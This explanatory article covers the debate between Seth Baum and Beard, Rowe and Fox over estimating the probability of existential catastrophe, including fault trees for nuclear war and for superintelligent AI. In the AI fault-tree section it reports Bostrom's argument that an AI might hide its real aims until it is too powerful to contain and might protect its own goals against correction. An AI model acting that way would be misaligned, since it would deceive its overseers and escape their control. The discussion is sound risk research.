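# Seth Baum on quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe

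## The exchange between Baum and Beard, Rowe and Fox

Existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that would bring down human civilisation or end the human species. The usual candidates are nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence. People who study these hazards often estimate their probability, for example per year or per century, and use the estimates to decide which deserve attention first. A short exchange of papers in 2019 and 2020 dealt with where such estimates come from and how far to trust them.

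The exchange began in 2020, when Simon (SJ) Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox published *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* in the journal *Futures*. The paper surveys how researchers estimate existential risk. Seth Baum responded in the same journal with *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, and the three wrote a brief reply. Baum is a risk analyst who has applied quantitative methods especially to nuclear war and artificial intelligence. He directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonprofit think tank that he and Tony Barrett founded in 2011.

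Both sides use "existential catastrophe" broadly, for the collapse of global civilisation or anything worse. Beard and colleagues chose a wide definition because the estimates they reviewed were based on several understandings of the term. Their definition is close to Baum's own usage in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2019), which defines a global catastrophe as the collapse of modern global civilisation. Many other writers reserve "existential catastrophe" for extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, as summarised in the EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*, counts a collapse only if humanity never recovers from it. Using an estimate based on the broad definition as if it were based on the narrow one would overstate the risk, because it includes collapses from which people would recover.

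### Why the probability is hard to estimate

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing last year's fires by the number of houses. Nobody can do this for the collapse of modern civilisation, because there is only one and it has never collapsed. Rowe and Beard (2018) note in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, a forerunner of the *Futures* evaluation, that extinction has no relative frequency because humanity has never gone extinct. Baum agrees, writing in GCRI's notice of *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that past event data cannot be used to quantify the risk because the most severe catastrophes have never happened. Nobody can check a forecast of the end of the world afterwards, either. Such predictions allow no experimental verification, "at least not more than once", according to the astronomer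 Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote.

Smaller events that could set off a catastrophe do leave records, but a short record can mislead. Beard and colleagues give the example of an analyst with 100 years of data on asteroids of a certain size, which strike Earth with a true probability of 0.004 a year, or once every 250 years on average. The chance of no strike in those 100 years is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67 per cent. An analyst who took such an empty record at face value would put the probability at zero.

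Geology offers much longer records of impacts and eruptions, but these are also distorted, because researchers can only study the history of a planet on which researchers came to exist. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this observation selection effect makes estimates drawn from observed frequencies systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers. Suppose there are 1,000 Earth-like planets, each with a 90 per cent chance of a sterilising impact before intelligent life can develop. About 100 planets escape. Scientists appear only on those, and all of them find a geological record with no sterilising impact. They would naturally infer that such impacts are very rare, although about 900 of the 1,000 planets had one. Survivors would find the same record if the danger were small, so they can learn little about the danger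 from it.

The selection effect is strongest for extinction. A disaster that caused a civilisation to collapse but left survivors could still appear in the records their descendants read, so for collapse the bigger obstacle is the lack of cases. Beard and colleagues note that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom allowed for the selection effect when they estimated the danger from particle physics experiments, but that most other analysts ignore it.

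Even a perfect count of past eruptions or wars would cover only the triggers of global catastrophes, which tend to also involve a systemic collapse that spreads the damage around the world and a failure to take adequate precautions. The risk also changes as people respond to it, since they may react to an alarming estimate with efforts that make it wrong. To deal with this, Beard and colleagues assume business as usual, meaning that people keep reducing a risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, though they add that economic development can also make global systems more fragile.

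### Frequencies, degrees of belief and deep uncertainty

Frequentists base a probability on how often something happens over many repetitions, as with throws of a die. Bayesians treat it as a subjective degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in. Such a probability is not arbitrary because, as Beard and colleagues stress, people who state one have to give their reasons, and others can then challenge or update it. Only a degree of belief makes sense for an event without precedent. Rowe and Beard report that almost all scholars of existential risk accept this approach, while some policymakers in public health still prefer frequencies.

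The rule for revising a belief is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose one analyst gives a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 20 per cent. Both then learn something that is twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first analyst moves to about 2 per cent and the second to about 33 per cent. After ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength, they would be at roughly 91 and 99.6 per cent and would largely agree. Most sciences eventually gather that much evidence, but the study of existential risk mostly does not, so the starting belief, or prior, keeps its influence. Beard and colleagues conclude that any technique that helps produce better priors can be very useful in this field, even one they otherwise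 rate poorly.

Revising a belief in this way requires a model of how the catastrophe would come about and what evidence would point to it. Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. This is worse than having a wide range. Rowe and Beard cite a range of 0.001 to 7 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, for the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, derived from work by Barrett, Baum and a colleague. The top of the range is 7,000 times the bottom, but the analysts had a model and could state their confidence in its result.

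An estimated probability can change without new evidence when the model behind it is in doubt. *What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on existential risk from AI, discusses a model in which catastrophe happens only if four layers of protection fail. Someone with no further information might give each layer a 50 per cent chance of success, given that the layer before it has failed. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. The paper argues that the layers overlap. One is alignment, meaning that AI systems have the aims their makers intended, and another is human oversight of those systems. Some methods of oversight rely on AI, and those methods fail whenever alignment fails. As an extreme illustration, if all oversight were of that kind, it could never help once alignment had failed, and the chance of catastrophe would double to 12.5 per cent.

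### From the 2013 evaluation to the rejoinder

In 2013, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel objected in the journal *Risk Analysis* that researchers and commissions were calling the risk of human extinction high without any rigorous method suited to the purpose. They compared seven ways to estimate the risk, from asking people for a number to computer-intensive modelling of possible worlds. Their criteria included effort, transparency, and credibility with academics and policymakers.

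Some of these methods are very different from estimating a single probability. In what Tonn and Stiefel call evidential reasoning, an assessor gives one number for how strongly each piece of evidence supports survival and another for how strongly it supports extinction. The two numbers need not add up to one. Beard and colleagues give the example of evidence about how well humans adapt to environmental change. An assessor might take it to suggest a 30 per cent probability that humanity survives the next 1,000 years and a 10 per cent probability that it does not, leaving the other 60 per cent uncommitted. A mathematical rule then combines the numbers for all the evidence.

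Tonn and Stiefel recommended that researchers combine the methods, and that a panel of experts see the results of every method before giving an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues endorse most of their recommendations but reject the panel, because they think it would blur quite different perspectives into one and its cost would deter researchers. Their other reservation is that Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods from an ideal standpoint, while in practice researchers still used them piecemeal.

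Beard and colleagues accordingly started their own evaluation from existing practice. It went online on 3 December 2019 and appeared in volume 115 of *Futures*. They collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and assessed the methods behind them, along with some methods that nobody had yet tried on existential risk. The criteria were rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. They found no uniquely best method and advised researchers to choose one that suits their purpose and resources. They also found that 45 per cent of the sources, including every one on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

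Beard and colleagues' sharpest complaint is that researchers in the field still frequently cite badly made estimates when better ones exist. In one case of careless citation, several sources give a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani as their source for a figure on existential risk, but Pisani never published the paper and they could find no version of it online. They are less critical of a much-cited 1990 estimate of the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions. It is higher than most others and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic, but an outlying estimate may still be right. Beard and colleagues attribute much of the bad practice to concern for reputation, because researchers who admit uncertainty look less credible and those who spell out their reasoning give critics something to attack.

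The evaluation sets one matter aside almost entirely. It deals with how probable a threat is and leaves open how severe the result would be. Baum's reply begins there, and it makes three main claims:

- The probability of existential catastrophe from a given event is the probability that the event occurs multiplied by the probability that it then proves severe enough to count.
- The easier a method is to use, the poorer its results tend to be, or as Baum, in *Academic Publications*, puts it, the best methods "are also the most difficult to implement".
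- Decision-makers only sometimes need the probability, so analysts should aim their work at real decisions about managing risk.

The reply appeared in volume 123 of *Futures*, dated October 2020, but Baum listed it as a new paper on 10 August. The rejoinder, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), is dated 27 July because Beard, Rowe and Fox had read Baum's text before the volume came out. They raise three points for further thought. Terms like "existential catastrophe" can express a value judgement as well as a description. Researchers could easily improve both rigour and accessibility, even granting Baum's point that there is a trade-off between them. The context in which someone states a probability affects what kind of claim is appropriate. In 2024 Beard and colleagues reprinted the original evaluation as chapter 6 of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

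In their critical survey, Beard and colleagues hold that nobody can set priorities among existential risks, or weigh one risk against another, without quantifying them. Baum called the survey "excellent". They called his reply to it "very valuable" and reported that they were in "broad agreement" with him. Beard and Rowe both worked at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Baum has been a research affiliate since 2017, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025).

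Both sides are also somewhat wary of numbers. Rowe and Beard warned in 2018 that an erroneous or overconfident estimate may lead to a worse outcome than no estimate. In a letter announcing his reply, Baum called quantification important because many decisions could depend on it, but in the reply he argues that plenty of other decisions do not.

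## Estimating the event and its severity

A nuclear war or an asteroid impact would not necessarily bring down civilisation. That would also depend on how much damage it did and how well the survivors coped. This is why Baum multiplies two probabilities:

probability of existential catastrophe = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the initial event occurs. P2 is the probability that, if it does, the harm reaches the severity threshold, here the collapse of global civilisation. To find P2, an analyst estimates how likely each level of harm would be and adds up the probabilities of the levels at or above the threshold. P2 does not measure severity, so two events can have the same P2 even if one would leave billions of survivors and the other none.

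The two factors need different research. P1 depends on how the event starts, and analysts can often estimate it with the usual methods of risk analysis. P2 depends on whether the survivors could keep themselves fed, supplied and organised. For solar storms, P1 has stayed roughly the same while P2 has risen. The Carrington event, a solar storm in 1859, disrupted telegraph systems. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, cites estimates that storms of that size occur once every 100, 150 or 500 years. Such storms did practically no harm for most of human history, but one today could disrupt power networks, satellites, pipelines and aviation. However, nobody has explicitly studied whether such a storm could cause a collapse.

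P1 is also better known than P2 for pandemics. Baum cites an estimated annual probability of 1.6 per cent for a pandemic that kills at least 0.1 per cent of humanity, or about 7.8 million people. COVID-19 had probably passed that mark by early 2022 without threatening to bring down civilisation. The annual probability of a pandemic that does threaten civilisation is therefore probably below 1.6 per cent, but Baum finds it hard to be more exact.

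Even research on severity often stops before estimating the harm to people. In 1983 a team of atmospheric scientists calculated that particles from a large nuclear war could cool the middle latitudes by up to 35°C. Later models produced estimates of around 10°C. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people would die. Baum (2024) points out in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* that Carl Sagan's influential 1983 article based its link between cooling and crop failure on a private communication with two people. Researchers have since applied detailed crop models, mostly to smaller wars, but have hardly studied the economic and political effects.

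### Where the threshold lies

An invented example shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose an event has a 20 per cent chance of occurring, so that P1 is 0.20, and that an analyst expects the following death tolls if it does:

| Share of humanity killed | Probability, given the event |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.60 |
| 10–50% | 0.25 |
| 50–90% | 0.10 |
| Over 90% | 0.05 |

If the threshold is the death of 50 per cent of humanity, P2 is 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.15, and the probability of existential catastrophe is 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 per cent. The probability falls to 1 per cent with a threshold of 90 per cent and rises to 8 per cent with a threshold of 10 per cent. These thresholds are plausible. The published definitions of global catastrophe that Baum lists include the death of 10 per cent of humanity, of 25 per cent, and of one billion people, about an eighth of the people now alive.

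An early reader of Baum's reply objected that its diagram shows the threshold as a single line, although nobody knows where the line belongs. Even if analysts knew that a nuclear war would destroy every state and kill 99 per cent of the population, they still couldn't be sure whether civilisation would ever recover. The reader suggested giving the threshold a probability distribution. In the invented example, someone who thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 50 or 90 per cent would average the results for the two thresholds and get 2 per cent.

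The reader accepted that this refines the formula without overturning it, because doubt about the threshold can go into P2. The average of 0.15 and 0.05 is 0.10, and 0.20 × 0.10 is again 2 per cent. Keeping the two doubts apart is still useful because different research would reduce them. Better models of war and famine would narrow the range of death tolls, while research on how many losses a civilisation can withstand would narrow the threshold. Deaths are also only a rough guide to collapse, which Baum defines as a large loss of a population's cultural and technological development, with or without a large fall in numbers.

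Baum had already written about this uncertainty in the case of asteroids, which he considers probably the best understood of all global catastrophic risks. In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (2018), he surveyed the literature and found that it deals mainly with the physical and environmental effects of an impact. Studies describe direct injuries fairly well, but for the human effects of worldwide environmental damage, they mostly assume a threshold beyond which an impact becomes a global catastrophe. Baum argues that this threshold is deeply uncertain and "may not even exist". The chance of catastrophe might rise with the size of the asteroid without jumping at any point.

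Estimates of the danger from asteroids depend heavily on the assumed threshold for catastrophe. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) discusses an estimate of 91 deaths a year, averaged over very long periods. About half of these expected deaths come from impacts above the threshold, which was assumed to be well below the best estimate at the time, an asteroid 3 kilometres across. In a NASA presentation, Mathias (2019) described the standard model of an impact's global effects as "completely based on assumptions". These effects range from disrupted regional weather to human extinction, and they are the largest hazard in the assessments that use the model.

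Baum suggests that policymakers respond to the uncertainty by setting cautious boundaries, as some environmental scientists do for human pressure on the planet. He proposes a boundary of 100 metres in diameter for global environmental effects. An asteroid of that size has about 1/27,000 the volume of a 3-kilometre asteroid. He proposes a second boundary of 1 metre because a military might mistake the explosion of a small asteroid for a nuclear attack.

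Both boundaries follow from a more general argument, which Baum sets out in the climate paper, that greater uncertainty calls for more caution. If the best estimate of the harm lies below the threshold, a wider spread of possible outcomes usually puts more of them above it. Suppose the best estimate is 20 points of harm below the threshold and the possible outcomes follow a bell curve. About 2 per cent of the outcomes exceed the threshold if the standard deviation is 10 points, and about 16 per cent do if it is 20 points. If the best estimate lies above the threshold, a wider spread instead makes the harm more likely to stay below it.

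Baum concludes that climate change should count as a global catastrophic risk until research rules out a catastrophe, or at least shows that it would happen only in trivially rare cases. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the risk. But almost any poorly understood hazard has some chance of exceeding the threshold, so the conclusion is useful in practice only if someone decides how small a chance may be ignored, and Baum gives no figure. He also notes that, according to some theories, analysts cannot draw a probability distribution when uncertainty is high enough. In that case they could not calculate P2.

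### Slow and simultaneous catastrophes

Baum's reply mentions two complications in relating probability to severity. One is that catastrophes happen at different speeds. P1 is easy to define for an asteroid impact, which happens on a particular day. Climate change is already under way, so if the initial event is any amount of warming, P1 is 1 and only P2 remains to be estimated. An analyst could instead choose a more specific event, such as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, but its probability would depend partly on how people respond in the meantime.

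Speed also affects P2, but not always in the same direction. Baum notes that people have more time to adapt to a gradual change, but they may also feel less pressure to do so. A slow catastrophe may also last longer. The particles that cause a nuclear winter fall out of the atmosphere within years, whereas the effects of greenhouse warming persist for centuries or more.

A definition with a time limit can exclude slow catastrophes. Baum quotes a definition by Luke Kemp and colleagues that requires the loss of 25 per cent of the global population and severe disruption of critical systems within "years or decades". A population that shrank by half over three centuries would not meet it. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that it is a mistake to focus on sudden disasters, because slower and less direct paths to the same outcome are just as deadly and potentially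 more likely.

The other complication is that catastrophes can coincide. Adding up the risks from separate events leaves out the extra damage if a second disaster strikes before people have recovered from the first. In another invented example, two independent events each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring in a given period. If only one occurs, the chance that civilisation collapses is 1 per cent, but if both occur, it is 30 per cent.

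- Exactly one event occurs with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. This adds 0.18 × 0.01, or 0.18 per cent, to the risk.
- Both events occur with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. This adds 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.30 per cent.

The total is 0.48 per cent. An analyst who assessed the two risks separately and added them would get 0.2 per cent (2 × 0.1 × 0.01), less than half the true figure. More than 60 per cent of the risk comes from the two events coinciding, which has only a 1 per cent chance.

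The gap grows if one event makes the other more likely. Suppose each still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of either rises to 50 per cent if the other occurs. The probability of both is then 5 per cent, and the total risk rises to 1.6 per cent, eight times the result of the separate assessments.

Baum describes a possible "double catastrophe" of this sort. To counteract global warming, a government might inject particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. If a severe pandemic interrupted the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were still dealing with the disease. A study of pandemics alone would probably miss this scenario. Studies of asteroids likewise left out accidental nuclear war, although Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid collision prompted some military reaction.

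Analysts cannot easily correct for such interactions. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) lists them as one of three main obstacles to assigning robust probabilities, along with extremely rare events and unprecedented ones. The 13 kinds of hazard in the survey by Beard and colleagues also make 78 possible pairs, each of which could need its own estimate of P2.

### What humanity's survival shows

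Some researchers have tried to avoid this detailed work, at least for natural hazards, by relying on humanity's long record of survival. The human species is about 200,000 years old and has not gone extinct. Baum uses a simple formula for estimating the probability of something that has never happened:

annual probability = 1 ÷ (3 × number of years without the event)

For 200,000 years, this gives about 2 in a million a year, or 0.2 per cent per thousand years. A more detailed study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the upper limit for extinction from natural causes at about 7 in 100,000 a year. Nuclear weapons had existed for only 77 years when Baum wrote, and the same formula gives about 0.4 per cent a year for them. Several authors have used this kind of reasoning to conclude that natural risks are much smaller than man-made ones. But the formula does not include what nuclear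 weapons can do, and its figure for them is higher only because their history is shorter.

Baum accepts part of the argument. If a natural hazard that nobody could survive were common, humans would probably not be here, even allowing for the observation selection effect. The one known natural hazard that present-day humans could not survive is a nearby stellar explosion, and Baum cites an estimated probability of 3 in a billion a year. Early humans also lived through at least one glacial cycle and several very large volcanic eruptions, including that of Mount Toba in Indonesia about 75,000 years ago.

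This record is much less informative about collapse. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and modern global civilisation is far younger. If its age is taken as 200 years for illustration, the formula gives an annual probability of collapse of 1 in 600, or about 15 per cent per century. This estimate is high because the record is so short, and it is not evidence of great danger.

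The formula also assumes that the probability stays constant, but people now depend on container ships and computer chips, which hunter-gatherers did not. Baum cites research suggesting that even moderate eruptions could now cause worldwide disruption if they struck the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, or Taiwan, a major producer of semiconductors. Nobody has worked out how large an eruption would have to be, in general, to cause a collapse. Asteroids too small to wipe out humanity might still bring down civilisation, and they strike more often than larger ones. Early humans could have survived many such impacts.

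Other changes have made people safer. The population is larger and more widely spread, medicine is better, and a space mission might deflect an approaching asteroid. Baum therefore concludes only that natural risks may be considerably larger than earlier studies found, and he does not quantify them. His argument gives people less reason to be complacent, but it does not show that P2 is high.

### A threshold that depends on values

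Better evidence about eruptions and supply chains would not settle what should count as an existential catastrophe. Beard and colleagues raised the concern in their rejoinder that the term can express a value judgement. Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* how much the choice of definition depends on such judgements.

The most factual definition that Greaves considers is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. An observer could tell whether this had happened without deciding how bad it was. But the definition leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors never rise above subsistence, and a totalitarian regime that rules the whole world permanently. To include such cases, one can define an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves acknowledges that "large" is vague and that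 90 per cent and 50 per cent would both be reasonable thresholds.

People also disagree about what is valuable. Some believe that humans harm other species so much that early human extinction would be good. Others give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. People with different values could agree on every physical consequence of a war and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

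Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he describes as the set of all possible futures that remain open. Baum calls this definition "unreasonably extreme" because an event that left even a minute chance of a good future would not meet it. Baum's example is 20°C of warming. Ord doubts that heat stress could cause an existential catastrophe even then, because people could survive on some coasts and at high altitudes. Baum replies that they might well not survive, for example if those places turned out to be unsuitable for farming.

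Greaves makes a similar point by imagining a world dictatorship that has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future could still happen, but it would be odd to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to define existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, meaning the value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. Another option is to count only losses that happen. The takeover would then have a 99 per cent chance of being an existential catastrophe, so Baum's P2 would be 0.99. A small chance of escape would lower P2 slightly without disqualifying the event, which answers much of Baum's objection.

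A threshold also treats all catastrophes above it alike. In the natural risks paper, Baum instead gives each catastrophe a moral weight, equal to its expected loss divided by the expected loss from extinction. For someone who counts only short-term harm, the death of half of humanity might have a weight of about 0.5. For someone who cares about the very distant future, the weight of a collapse depends largely on whether civilisation would recover. Ord and Nick Bostrom think a full recovery is very likely in most cases, which would make the weight small. Baum and colleagues were less optimistic in a 2019 paper. Baum does not estimate the weight, but he warns against assuming that it is close to 0 or 1.

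Averaging over different thresholds makes sense when the doubt is about facts, such as how many deaths a civilisation could withstand, but less so when people disagree about what matters. In the first invented example, the risk is 3 per cent for someone concerned about the death of half of humanity and 1 per cent for someone concerned only about the death of 90 per cent. The average, 2 per cent, is wrong for both. Analysts can avoid this by giving the probability of reaching each level of harm, so that readers can apply their own thresholds. Mathias includes such a graph for asteroids, showing the annual probability of an impact that affects at least a given number of people. This kind of graph still needs a scale of harm, and a scale that counted only deaths would miss a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody.

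## Choosing a method: quality against effort

Once analysts have settled what they are estimating, they need a way to arrive at a number. Beard and colleagues compare ten:

- Analytical arguments reason from general premises, such as humanity's likely position in the whole of human history, without evidence about any particular hazard.
- Toy models derive a probability from a few assumptions and some historical data, for example by multiplying the chances of each event in a chain.
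- Fault trees break a failure down into the combinations of smaller events that would cause it.
- Bayesian networks use a similar diagram but let the probability of each event depend on others, and analysts can update them as evidence comes in.
- Adapted large models apply detailed models from other research, such as climate models, to extreme outcomes.
- Individual opinion is one person's judgement, with or without stated reasons.
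- Opinion surveys take the average or median of many people's judgements.
- Weighted aggregation also combines judgements but gives some people's more weight, for example because they have predicted well before.
- Structured elicitation tries to improve experts' judgements before combining them. In the Delphi technique, experts give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own.
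- Prediction markets let people trade on whether something will happen, and the price serves as the probability.

The ratings run from Very Low to High. A high rating for accessibility means a method is easy to use. An asterisk marks a rating that Beard and colleagues were less sure of.

| Method | Accessibility | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | High | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low |
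| Individual opinion | High | Low/Medium | Very Low | Low |
| Toy models | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium* | Medium | Low | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium* | Medium | Low | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium* | Medium | Low | Medium* |
| Weighted aggregation | Low | Low/Medium | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Low | High/Medium | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | Low | High/Medium | High | Medium* |
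| Adapted large models | Very Low | High | High | High |

Baum reviewed the ten methods and found that the easier ones tend to give poorer results. The table mostly fits this pattern. As a rough check, one can score Very Low as 0, Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, with half points for mixed ratings, and add up the last three columns. The three easiest methods average 1.8 points out of 9, the three with medium accessibility 4.3, and the three with low accessibility 5.8. Adapted large models, the hardest to use, score the full 9. But the same three people judged both the ease and the quality of each method, and they call their assessment informal, so the pattern in the table is not independent evidence for Baum's claim.

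Weighted aggregation is the clear exception, because it is harder to use than a plain survey yet rates no better on anything and slightly worse on rigour. In Roger Cooke's version, experts first answer test questions with known answers, and the judgements of those who do best get more weight. Studies in other fields have found this more accurate than a simple average. But nobody can test experts on their record of predicting the collapse of civilisation, so the extra work adds little. Structured elicitation is about as demanding but rates higher, because experts have to explain their judgements and can learn from one another.

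Baum says only that better analysis will generally take more investment, so some effort may still be wasted. Some ratings of the most demanding methods also reflect their promise more than their performance. Beard and colleagues knew of nobody who had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly. Large models deserve their top ratings only if someone adapts them well, and most of their makers did not design them with catastrophes in mind. Extreme results are outliers in such models, and researchers disagree about whether to take them seriously or dismiss them as failures of the model.

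### What cheap methods risk

Analysts using the same easy method can reach very different answers. One version of the doomsday argument, which is based on humanity's place in its own history, gives a chance of less than 2.5 per cent that humanity will not survive another 5,100 years. Another version gives a 20 per cent chance that it will not survive the next century.

Toy models use more evidence, but their results can differ even more. Some virologists alter influenza viruses to study how they might become more dangerous. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used a toy model to estimate the risk that this work would cause a pandemic, and Ron Fouchier used the same model. It combines the probability of a laboratory worker becoming infected and the probability of a biosecurity failure. Beard and colleagues report that the results differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

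The gap came from the analysts' inputs to the model. Fouchier, for example, stressed that estimates based on old accident records have to allow for rising safety standards. A more elaborate model with the same inputs would not have removed the disagreement. But a toy model has very few inputs and nothing to check them against, so one questionable choice can determine the result. After comparing two estimates for severe solar storms, one researcher concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

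Toy models can also exaggerate uncertainty. Suppose an analyst multiplies two independent factors, each with a 5 per cent chance of being above its stated range. The chance that both are above their ranges is only 0.25 per cent, so multiplying the two upper limits gives a much more extreme figure than either limit alone.

### Two fault trees

A fault tree connects events with AND and OR gates. If a failure requires two independent events, each with a probability of 10 per cent, the AND gate gives a 1 per cent probability of failure. If either event is enough, the OR gate gives 19 per cent.

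In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built such a tree for a war between the United States and Russia that begins with a false alarm. One side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counterattack. The tree leaves out deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches, and it covers only P1, the probability that the war occurs.

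In the American warning system, a signal from one type of sensor leads operators to hold a conference and investigate. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the signal, they hold a more serious conference, which happened either twice a year or not at all. Only an alarm that still looks convincing reaches the president, who must decide whether to launch. The tree joins these steps with AND gates and uses OR gates to combine the two countries, calm periods and crises, and two sources of error: ordinary false alarms and a terrorist nuclear attack that resembles an attack by the other country. During a crisis, a single unresolved signal may be enough to lead to a launch.

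Barrett and colleagues gave most inputs a range. They put the annual probability of a crisis between 0 and 6 per cent, with 2 per cent the most likely value because they counted one such crisis in 50 years, over Cuba in 1962. They assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. For failures that had never happened, they first treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then revised those odds using the record. They knew of only one false alarm that led a leader to explicitly consider a nuclear response, when Russia detected a Norwegian scientific rocket in 1995. With so little data, their method would still give an average launch probability of 1 in 3 after one such alarm without a launch.

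They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing new inputs from the ranges each time, and obtained these annual probabilities:

| Result | Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | Leaders might believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent interval | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |

The range of 0.001 to 7 per cent that Rowe and Beard cite matches the lowest and highest limits in this table, so it appears to combine two sets of assumptions. Even under one set, the upper limit is hundreds or thousands of times the lower limit.

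The fault tree produced a figure similar to Martin Hellman's earlier estimate, which used a much simpler method. Hellman estimated that deterrence between the two countries had about a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. His figure covers every route to nuclear war, while the fault tree's median of 0.9 per cent covers only false alarms. The fault tree's main advantage is that analysts can use it to test ways to reduce the risk. If one country moved its missile submarines far from the other's coast, leaders would have more time to recognise a false alarm, and the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent. If both did so, it would fall to 0.3 per cent.

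These results depend on old data, because the American warning command stopped releasing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s. The model also assumes that Russia's system works much like the American one. Barrett and colleagues think some inputs are too high, but omitting other routes to war may make the total too low. They advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single figure.

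In 2018 Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville extended the tree to all the important routes to nuclear war between any states. They also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but did not calculate an overall probability. Baum explains that the record is ambiguous and scholars disagree about how close the incidents came to war.

A fault tree can also locate a disagreement between experts. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, applied one to a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans across a wide range of tasks. The tree has six conditions joined by AND gates, and the dispute concerns three of them:

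| Condition for catastrophe | Probability from Bostrom's arguments | Probability from Goertzel's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Bostrom warns that an AI might hide its real aims until it is too powerful to contain, while Goertzel expects a less capable AI to reveal such aims first. They also disagree about how hard it is to teach an AI human values. Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, whereas Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on similar values, which humans might find acceptable.

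The two results differ by a factor of about five. Containment contributes a factor of 1.2, compared with 2.25 for the goals people give the AI and 1.9 for the goals it gives itself. If these numbers are roughly right, research on goals would do more to settle the dispute than research on containment. But Baum and colleagues inferred the numbers from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings, with little effort and mainly for illustration. They got a result of 0.25 when they weighted the arguments by their own view of each. They also set the other three conditions to 1 without justification, and they acknowledge that other plausible positions could move the result almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

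Even so, breaking the problem into parts can reveal a trade-off that a single opinion would hide. Isolating an AI makes it easier to contain but may make it harder for the AI to learn human values. Suppose, for illustration, that isolation lowers the chance of failed containment from 0.5 to 0.4 but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 0.5 to 0.7. The product of the two rises from 0.25 to 0.28, so isolation slightly increases the overall risk.

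A detailed model can still be wrong as a whole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) warn in *Probing the Improbable* that this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose a model gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is badly flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possible flaw alone contributes 1 in 100,000, ten times the calculated figure. More work on such a model is worthwhile if it uncovers mistakes, but not if it only adds decimal places. An estimate near 1 per cent, like the one for nuclear war, is much less sensitive to a small chance of error.

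### Improvements that cost little

Beard and colleagues replied to Baum that researchers could easily improve rigour and accessibility, and their original evaluation gives several examples. Someone giving a personal estimate can explain the reasoning behind it and say how uncertain it is. Researchers can also follow the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in using one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how confident they are.

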